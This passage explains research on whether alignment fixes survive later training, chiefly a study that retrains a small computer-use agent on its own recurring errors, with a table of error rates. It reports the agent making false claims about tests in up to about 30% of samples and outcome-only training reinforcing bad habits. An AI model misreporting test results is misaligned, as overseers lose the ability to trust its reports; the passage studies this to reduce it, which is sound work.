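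Later training is a particular concern because it could undo a correction, and developers seldom stop training after making one. In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic had Claude develop training methods that reduced several narrow alignment failures, but the experiment did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Training aimed at particular mistakes

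General training may leave a specific bad habit untouched, or even strengthen it, as long as the final result is good. Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *MiRL*, instead trained a model on its own recurring mistakes. The model, with 4 billion parameters, carries out computer tasks by typing commands. Their method has four steps:

1. They let the model attempt tasks in 2,017 environments while a stronger model flagged and corrected its bad steps. This produced 12,746 errors.
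2. Another model sorted the errors. Eight types, such as false claims about tests, made up 52.1% of them.
3. For each type, they took moments just before the model had made that mistake, rebuilt the state of the computer by rerunning the earlier commands, and let the model continue from there. Only 219 of 640 such moments could be reproduced exactly.
4. The model earned a reward only if its work passed the tests and a judge, after reading its next five steps, found that it had avoided the mistake.

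Tian and colleagues then measured four of the mistakes in situations the model hadn't trained on, using both the judge from training and a second one. They compared the results with TMax-4B, a version of the same model that other researchers had trained on far more environments with a reward for passing the tests alone:

| Mistake and judge | Before training | TMax-4B | MiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tests, training judge | 26.7% | 22.5% | 8.1% |
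| False claims about tests, second judge | 29.8% | 28.4% | 11.7% |

On average, the model trained with MiRL repeated the four mistakes 43 to 57% less often than before. The second judge agreed, which suggests that the model hadn't simply learned to satisfy the first. Rewarding results alone had raised the share of samples in which TMax-4B made the mistake of printing binary files as text from 4.1% to 21.9%. According to one judge, it had also made the model more likely to retry a failed command without fixing the cause, but according to the other, it had made this less likely.

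Both the starting points and the extra reward mattered. Without either, training on the environments where the mistakes had occurred lowered the score on a standard set of tasks from 43.4% to 37.4%. Starting just before the mistakes added 7.9 points, and requiring the model to avoid them added another 6.5, for a final score of 51.8%. That beat TMax-4B's 47.4% with about a third as many training attempts. But Tian and colleagues trained only one model, once with each method, and it still made false claims about tests in roughly one sample in ten.
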